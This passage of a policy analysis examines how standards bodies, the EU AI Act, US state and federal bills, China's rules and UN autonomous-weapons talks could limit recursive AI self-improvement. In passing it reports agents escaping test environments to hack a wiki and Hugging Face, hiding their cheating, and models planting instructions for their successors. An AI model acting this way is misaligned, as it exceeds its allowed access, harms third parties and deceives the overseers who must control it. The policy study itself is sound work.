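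OpenAI would let governments decide whether to adopt the standards, and it rules out licences and mandatory prerelease review. It compares the arrangement to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

The aviation comparison supports stricter rules than OpenAI proposes. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments must notify the UN's civil aviation agency when their rules differ from its standards. National authorities must also certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. Banking is a closer match, because the capital standards that central bankers and regulators agree on in Basel have no legal force until each country adopts them. Countries have adopted them at different speeds and with local changes, which is the fragmentation that OpenAI wants to avoid.

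OpenAI does want mandatory rules in the United States. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that it urged Congress on 10 September to require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports for the most advanced systems. An international standard could supply the technical content of such a law. However, OpenAI may not want the tester to have a veto. Under its June policy blueprint, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would evaluate models and recommend safeguards, but "not ... approve or block deployments".

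The largest gap in participation is China, which is not on OpenAI's list of countries with institutes. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes cooperation between institutes as a way for "democracies and like-minded nations" to share evaluations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, said in February that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in these talks (NIST, 2026). Chinese officials could reasonably see a standard developed through these talks as an American one.

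### Companies writing their own limits

Standards bodies rely on experts, and most experts on frontier AI work for the companies that the standards would limit. The legal scholar Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems.

According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company takes part in the main international committee on AI standards and in a US government consortium on AI measurement. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. OpenAI could therefore help write both a standard and the test for compliance, even though a strict trigger for human review could delay its plan to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

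OpenAI's record shows how much disclosure depends on the definition of an incident. In spring 2026, its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). If companies set the severity levels, they could place such cases below the lowest one.

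On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework and reports on six other cases, which included models inserting instructions for future versions of themselves. An RSI standard should require developers to report this behaviour even if it does no damage, because it is an early form of a model influencing its successor without permission. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

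Public authorities don't always set better thresholds. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to Californian officials, the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The US government's framework for examining models before release is secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests copying export controls, for which the government has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An RSI standard could likewise make public the score that triggers a duty but keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them.

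Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the company it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that FAA officials had not fully understood a flight-control system involved in both crashes.

Excluding the companies would produce a worse standard, since they have the data and know how their research works. They could draft the measurement methods, governments could set the levels that trigger a review or a halt, and assessors the companies don't choose could check the results. OpenAI's proposal includes consultation with independent experts and academics, but consultation doesn't determine who has the final vote.

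### What the standards bodies have produced

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are the European Union, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

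The network finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. It covers tests that a computer can score. It recommends, for example, that evaluators hold back 20–30% of the questions until the final run, save complete logs, and check whether a model cheated or noticed it was being tested. This advice would improve any measurement of research ability. But the document does not cover tests of AI agents, and agents do most automated research.

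Members have some experience with agents from a joint exercise on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, described in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. Their next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute.

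The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are independent bodies whose members represent national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, was set up in 2017 and has an American secretariat, and China takes part in it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes AI standards, mostly for communications networks.

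| Body | Document | Status | Relevance to self-changing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | 22989, on AI terms | Published 2022 | Defines continual learning but sets no limits |
| ISO/IEC | 42001, on managing AI in an organisation | Published 2023 | Includes controls on risk assessment and event logs |
| ISO/IEC | TS 8200, on controllability | Published 2024 | Describes how people can take control of an automated system |
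| ISO/IEC | 42119-8, on testing generative AI | Proposed April 2026 | Would standardise benchmarks and tests by simulated attackers |
| ITU | Y.3173, on intelligent networks | Approved 2020 | Grades how far a network runs without people |
| ITU | Y.3061, on autonomous networks | Approved 2023 | Describes networks that experiment with and adapt their own controls |
| ITU | F.781.2, on medical software | Approved 2024 | Sets quality checks for software that uses machine learning |

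These standards are all voluntary, and none sets a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The closest to a ready-made tool may be Y.3173, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists among its references. Y.3173 divides the running of a network into stages, such as collecting data, analysing it and making decisions, and assesses whether people or machines do each one. Experts could grade the stages of AI research in the same way, from choosing a question to judging the result. A regulator could then see whether people still controlled the important stages, which a single percentage would not show.

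Someone would have to propose the work, and any national body could do so in response to the survey on future standards that JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee of SC 42, is conducting. The American think tank IFP recommends that countries with AI institutes jointly write guidelines for the risks of automated AI research, and that the United States and China use their own dialogue to write guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. The second recommendation would involve China, which OpenAI's plan leaves out.

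### Speed and force

An ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication. If work on a standard for recursive self-improvement began in January 2027, it would be published around the start of 2030, almost two years after OpenAI expects to have its automated researcher. The institutes' network took 20 months to produce its first guidance, which does not cover agents.

Treaties can be much slower than technical standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 17 years after formal talks began in 1980, partly because governments had to settle political questions that a standards committee can avoid. A committee can also update a test without asking every parliament to ratify the change. To save time, the institutes could publish within months a provisional method for measuring research automation and leave ISO to refine it. The method and the threshold should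 be in separate documents, so that governments can change the threshold as soon as a new model makes it useless.

Technical standards are not legally binding by themselves, and developing them faster would not change that. A developer could keep perfect logs and pass every shutdown drill, then let AI agents design its next model without human direction. Even if a standard required human approval, the worst penalty for ignoring it would be the loss of a voluntary certificate.

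A certificate could still cover a company's internal work if it applied to the whole organisation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, auditors already examine how a company manages AI, not just the product it sells. Governments could refuse to buy models from a developer without an RSI certificate, or keep those models off their markets, which would put pressure on a company that depends on sales. A developer willing to keep its best model for its own research would lose much less, and only a law could require it to stop.

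## National and regional laws

Some regulators already ask manufacturers of software that will change after approval to describe the changes in advance. This is practical for a heart monitor but much harder for a model whose developers can't predict what it will learn to do. Laws on frontier models mostly require companies to assess risks and report them to a regulator. By early December 2026, none of the United States, China or the European Union had prohibited recursive self-improvement (RSI).

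### A medical device that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. This review is slow for software that its maker keeps retraining. According to the FDA (2025), Apple applied on 21 February 2025 for clearance of a feature that warns users of possible high blood pressure, and the FDA cleared it 202 days later, on 11 September.

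In December 2022 Congress created a shortcut, the predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
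- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Another Apple Watch feature has such a plan. It analyses the wearer's pulse and gives a warning if the rhythm suggests atrial fibrillation, a common heart disorder. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes the plan as a list of software changes that marks out a "region of potential changes", with a protocol for checking each one. If the list allowed Apple to retrain the algorithm on recordings from more people, an update would go roughly like this:

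1. Apple confirms that the change is on the list.
2. It collects the data and retrains the algorithm as the protocol describes.
3. It tests the new version against the protocol's requirements. A version that fails can't go out under the plan.
4. It locks the algorithm, so that it stops changing, and releases it.
5. It revises the instructions to tell users what is different.

The details about the locking and the notice to users come from a copy of the FDA's file kept by Innolitics, a consultancy. If Apple wanted the feature to detect a different disease, it would have to apply again, because a plan covers only the changes it specifies. According to an FDA presentation, the device must also be safe and effective without any of those changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it later.

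The method assumes that the manufacturer can foresee the changes and set limits on them. A heart monitor, for example, does one job, and its maker can count the cases it misses. But if the limits let each update detect one percentage point fewer cases than the version before it, a device that began by detecting 90% might detect only 80% after ten updates. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

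The Apple feature also doesn't alter itself while people use it. When the FDA issued its guidance in December 2024, MedTech Dive reported that all AI devices then on the market were locked. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dosing would need limits on each adjustment as well as on the manufacturer's updates.

A frontier developer would struggle to write the first part of such a plan, since even OpenAI couldn't predict when its models would acquire some of their recent abilities. The protocol would be easier to copy. A regulator could require a company to set its tests before AI agents start work on a new model, and forbid the company to use that model for further research if it fails them.

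### Systems that keep learning under EU law

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the Act covers systems whether or not they continue to learn.

The EU AI Act's main rules on later changes concern high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. The provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43, changes that result from continued learning don't count if the provider determined and documented them in advance. This is a more general form of the FDA's method and relies on the same assumption.

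Article 15 adds a duty to address feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system that learned from its own past choices could reinforce its biases. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models have different rules. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. When the original provider trains the model further, the result counts as the same model and the provider's existing duties continue.

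The threshold of one third of the original training compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. If training methods become six times as efficient in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a modification just below the limit a year later could be equivalent to training with twice the original compute. The test also does not count gains from better tools, which use no training compute.

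### The EU's code of practice

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions the risk of models copying themselves or "training other models", which is the closest the text comes to addressing self-improvement.

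The Commission's July 2025 code of practice is more explicit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act.

Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The code names self-improvement, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models, among its possible causes. It also lists the ability to automate AI research as something that can make a model more dangerous. Signatories promise to:

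- define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached;
- carry out lighter evaluations at set points during development;
- continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable;
- report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own parameters to another place.

The third promise is stricter than most laws on AI because it covers development as well as release. However, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the limits can differ as widely as they do in the companies' existing policies.

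Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, a 3% fine equals about 11 days of sales, and losing access to the EU market would usually cost more. Forkast (2026) reports that the Commission has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

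### Whether research and internal use are exempt

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Under its preamble, a model that a company uses only internally doesn't count as being on the market if it isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. The scope of these exemptions matters a great deal for self-improvement because it takes place inside the company.

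A company that uses an unreleased model to write most of the training code for its next one could argue that customers buy the finished model and that the unreleased one is only a tool, like the other software its engineers use. The Commission could reply that the company couldn't provide the finished model without the unreleased one, or at least not on schedule. The preamble is consistent with both arguments, and the EU's courts haven't yet decided between them.

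The Act does not exempt real-world testing, but it is unclear whether an escape from a test environment counts as such. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. The agent that broke into Hugging Face acted in the real world, but OpenAI had not intended it to leave the test environment.

The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption excluded such tests from the law. The exemption is weaker for a model based on one that the company already sells, because the provider's duties last for the model's whole life and cover risks that arise during development. It is strongest for an entirely new model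 that never leaves the company.

On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations would concern agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems, not RSI. But if the Commission had to decide where research ends, its decision would also determine whether it can inspect models that are building their successors. A narrow interpretation would leave that work unregulated until the EU changed the law.

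### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their own models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model bypasses their oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

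Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, these companies must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of internal use. The public can't demand to see it. This work can change a lot in three months. Over the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents overtook its human researchers in workdays.

The law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This helps explain how a break-in at another company could fall below the threshold. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year.

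The compute threshold is also starting to exclude the models it was meant to cover. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, so they appear to be outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

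New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors first proposed banning the deployment of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. They dropped the ban in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul and largely adopted California's text, including its provisions on internal use. New York is stricter on reporting deadlines and penalties. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

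Neither state can order a company to stop automating its research. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), by the politicians behind these laws and a similar one in Illinois, acknowledges that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. Congress could also override the state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but argues that it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state laws.

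### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter federal bill on 3 September 2026 and released its full text on 23 September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Members of the British parliament have also proposed a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

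The definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either would be illegal. The first part changed during September. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* originally included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The best current models arguably meet that definition already. The version in the sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed people across most domains. Existing products are less likely to meet this definition, but a court would still have to decide how to count domains.

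The second part covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Because it would be impractical for prosecutors to wait for proof of this capability, the bill also forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

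Casar describes the last of these as a ban on "AI building AI", but the two phrases cover different things. A ban on systems that can modify their own functions depends on how a system works, so it could miss the team of agents and, unless it applied only to advanced models, cover the spam filter. A ban on "AI building AI" would cover the agents, and perhaps also the coding agent whose work an engineer approves. The press release has the best wording of the three, AI developing new AI "instead of humans", which would probably exclude the coding agent.

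An earlier Senate bill, S.2938, handled self-modification more carefully. According to Congress Docket's summary, its definition of superintelligence refers to systems that might modify themselves to get round human control, which a spam filter that learns does not do.

Like the Beijing red lines, the Sanders-Casar precursors cover abilities as well as actions, so the ban on deception could apply to existing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their cheating.

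The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Afterwards, companies would need a federal charter and would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before releasing them. They would also have to give regulators full access to systems, staff and buildings, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). This would let officials examine an internal project before it produced anything for sale, which neither state law does.

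The condition for ending the pause is easy to check, but meeting it would be weak evidence of safety. A president who wanted a permanent halt could leave posts empty, and one who disliked the law could fill them quickly and issue weak rules.

People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could have to surrender their technology for destruction, and could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this means forced dissolution. These penalties would worry a rich developer far more than a $1 million fine, but they also make it more important for researchers to know in advance what is illegal.

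Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unlikely to pass soon. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In November it was still in committee, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). President Trump told the UN in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", although he was using the word to mean AI in general.

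Some critics, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory pause in one country without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime, but the American pause would not depend on either. Casar answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating the companies, but it doesn't address the worry that Chinese developers would continue their work during the pause.

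Members of both parties have proposed narrower bills in the House. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed catastrophic risk. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a third, which would help federal evaluators track how much AI research frontier models can do on their own. Congress would need that information to set a threshold later, though the bill itself wouldn't stop any development.

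### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, without changing the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord's name therefore doesn't refer to AI that exceeds people.

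Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The promise to hire auditors goes beyond California's law, which doesn't require independent audits. The January standards will matter more for self-improvement. If they set out who must approve a large training run, or what records a company must keep of changes made by AI agents, auditors will have specific requirements to check. General wording about good management would leave each company to decide what its auditor checks.

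The accord has no penalties of its own. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that announced an audit and never carried one out could still face legal action. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would have much less legal risk.

### China's rules

Most of China's binding rules on algorithms apply to services for the public. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion have had to register them with the government and update the entry within ten working days if the registered details change. Providers report a change after making it, whereas the FDA and the EU ask for a description beforehand.

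China's generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023, require security assessments for some public services. They don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore automate its research with an unreleased model outside these rules. Its position is clearer than that of a European company relying on the EU's exemption.

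Since December 2023, China has required organisations to submit certain research projects to an ethics committee. Outside experts must also review the committee's decision on some of these projects, including those developing highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health. A project to build a self-improving model might qualify for outside review, but the list of projects that require it doesn't mention such models.

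China's official safety framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is more direct about loss of control. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with people for control, and the revision calls for people to keep ultimate control over AI. The framework is guidance, so a company can't be fined just for ignoring it. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for frontier developers. In its accompanying tests, the laboratory treats uncontrolled AI research by AI systems as a separate danger.

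An amendment to China's cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and supervising AI safety more closely. It sets no threshold, but Chinese officials could use it as a legal basis for more detailed rules.

| Measure | Status | Use inside the company | Power to stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Disputed | Can restrict sale; power over research disputed |
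| California's SB 53 | In force | Regular risk summaries to the state | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Part of the company's safety framework | None |
| Sanders-Casar bill | In committee | Covered, with access for regulators | Yes |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 | None |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | Exempt if there is no public service | None for exempt research |

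### What a few jurisdictions could do

The usual objection to national limits is that companies will move elsewhere or fall behind foreign rivals. This is a strong objection to a long pause, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by about six months.

The objection is much weaker against lighter rules. Suppose a law required a person to approve four decisions during each model's development, and each approval delayed the work by three days. The total delay would be 12 days, about 7% of a six-month project. Few companies would move their researchers and data centres abroad to avoid that. A government can also protect whistleblowers, require records that AI agents can't edit, and send in inspectors without waiting for other countries to do the same.

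Such rules can spread if foreign companies need access to the market of the country that makes them. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States passed a law requiring new oil tankers that used its ports to have double hulls, whatever flag they flew. Two years later the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a double-hull rule for new tankers worldwide, though it let shipbuilders use an equivalent design. Shipowners had little reason to build separate, cheaper tankers for other countries' ports.

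Without that pressure on foreign companies, a norm can take much longer to spread. In 1977 the United States prohibited its companies from bribing foreign officials. The companies complained that competitors from other countries could still pay bribes, and most other rich countries didn't agree to a similar ban until 1997. Limits on self-improvement could produce the same complaint, and at the present pace of AI development, a 20-year delay would be far too long.

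The EU could copy the tanker rule, because it already attaches conditions to how companies make their models. Under the AI Act, a provider that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the preamble applies this duty wherever the training took place. Legislators could similarly require every provider to show that a person approved the main steps in a model's development. The condition would be easier to enforce if California or China adopted it too, since a developer could keep one set of records for all of them. New York's decision to follow California's text already makes this possible on a small scale.

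Unlike a tanker, which has to enter a port to earn money, a model can earn money for a company that never sells it, because the company can use it to design other products. The EU could refuse to admit those products if it could trace how the company made them, but it couldn't enter a laboratory abroad and stop the work. The countries where developers keep their computers have that power, and for most frontier models that means the United States or China.

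## What the UN talks on autonomous weapons show

In 2013 governments agreed to discuss at the UN how to restrict autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. These talks are the closest test of whether a UN forum can limit software based on its properties, because some proposed rules concern weapons that change their own task or learn during a mission. By November 2026 negotiators had agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon, but not on whether any rules should be legally binding.

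### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would probably be a new protocol, and would apply only to the countries that accepted it.

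The convention's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts after three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes. Despite the name, its members speak for their governments, and many are diplomats or military lawyers. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to an official UN document (2025).

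The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. If each party had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Real objections aren't independent, because allies often act together, but the calculation shows how little opposition is needed to block a proposal. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that many countries wanted a ban in 2021, but the talks failed because several others, including the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel, opposed it.

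The rule also weakens texts before anyone votes, since supporters give up wording to keep the most reluctant country from objecting. By September 2026, 70 parties supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). They were a majority but could not start the negotiations.

### How self-learning entered the debate

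The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to limit civilian harm, and a commander can't do either without knowing what a weapon will strike.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. They wanted it to prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects, such as those controlled by machine learning, which they called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" (UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*).

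That phrase combines two properties, self-alteration and unpredictability, that a rule would have to separate. Engineers can train a program to recognise tanks and then lock its parameters so that it never changes during a mission, but it may still unexpectedly mistake a tractor for a tank. A missile's guidance software may keep adjusting itself to the wind in a completely predictable way. A ban on self-alteration would cover the harmless guidance software but not the unpredictable tank detector.

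The ICRC has since concentrated on predictability. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supports a prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. This approach would suit self-improving AI in one respect, because it applies regardless of how the software became unpredictable. But the weapons rule can rely on existing law to specify which effects matter, such as civilian deaths, and no comparable law specifies which effects an AI developer must be able to anticipate before letting a model work on its successor.

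### Defining software by what it can do

The experts disagreed about whether to define an autonomous weapon by its purpose or its abilities. Under a purpose test, a manufacturer could escape the rules by saying that it had designed a drone for human control, even if the drone could also attack alone. The group chose to define weapons by their abilities. According to an automatically generated UN transcript from 4 September 2026, the chair said that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing".

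The same choice would help a rule on self-improvement, since developers design general-purpose models for many tasks and could always say that building a successor wasn't one of them. The weapons text also avoids a problem with the Beijing red lines, under which merely owning a capable model could be a violation. The text covers weapons based on their abilities, but most of its prohibitions concern how people use them. An AI agreement could likewise cover every model able to automate research and forbid only particular uses of those models.

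### When a weapon changes its own task

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December 2025, contains the clause that comes closest to addressing self-alteration. Under this clause, governments should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This specifically includes changes made through "real-time machine learning", meaning learning while the weapon is operating.

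The draft doesn't define mission parameters, but they presumably include the kind of target, the area and the length of the operation. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack tanks in a particular valley for one hour:

- The drone changes its route to avoid a storm. The clause allows this, because the task is the same.
- It notices that lorries often travel with the tanks and adds lorries to its targets. This is what the clause is meant to prevent.
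- It learns during the flight to recognise tanks under snow and begins to attack snow-covered tractors too. Its official target is still tanks, so lawyers could argue about whether it has changed its task.
- Engineers retrain it overnight and approve the new version. The clause allows this, though another part of the draft recommends a legal review if the change significantly affects targeting.

The snow example would worry drafters of AI rules most, because a system can keep the goal a person gave it and still behave differently after learning a new way to recognise or pursue it. A rule on self-improving AI that protected only the stated goal would also fail to cover this kind of change.

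The word "significantly" leaves another loophole, because many small changes could add up until a weapon attacks very different targets. Comparing each version with the original, as with medical software, would catch this. The draft also doesn't specify whether "human intervention" means that an officer must approve each change or can authorise a whole range of changes before launch.

Turkey preferred the looser interpretation. Hours before the group adopted its final report in September, Turkey's delegate said that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. This suggests that a version of the clause was still in the text. Turkey also insisted that nothing in the report should require countries to share source code or training data. Governments that refuse to show each other a drone's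 code are unlikely to be more open about their most capable AI models.

The December draft states that governments "should" take this measure, so even a binding treaty with the same wording would only recommend it.

### The dispute over control and predictability

Delegates spent part of the September session discussing the chair's proposal to change "human judgement and control", which earlier drafts required, to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could imply that a person must supervise the weapon continuously, according to a transcript from the UN (2026). Greece preferred the original but accepted the new version. Singapore objected to another proposal, which would require that people be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, too little time for a person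 to intervene meaningfully.

The ICRC answered that the laws of war don't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, as long as people control its effects. They can do this beforehand, for example by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates. A company running thousands of research agents could similarly limit the agents' computing power and running time before starting them. But a developer may not know what a new training method will produce, whereas a commander can at least estimate what a drone might hit in a small valley during one hour.

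Negotiators also argued about four properties that a weapon's software should have. In ordinary technical use, a system is predictable if people can foresee what it will do, reliable if it consistently works as intended, explainable if people can understand why it produced a result, and traceable if they can reconstruct the data and steps behind that result. In another transcript from the UN (2026), Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Australia wanted to add "adequately" before such terms, since no system is perfectly predictable. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones, thought any responsible user would want a weapon to be predictable and reliable.

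Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that an earlier draft left out the words "predictability", "reliability" and "traceability", and that some participants wanted them put back. The chair's July draft restored them, but negotiators removed them again in September. The final text also lost its references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia and the United States among others. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the two delegations brought about ten lawyers each and worked on the text in closed session for around 15 hours. They also deleted a requirement for a person to check certain targets that AI had identified.

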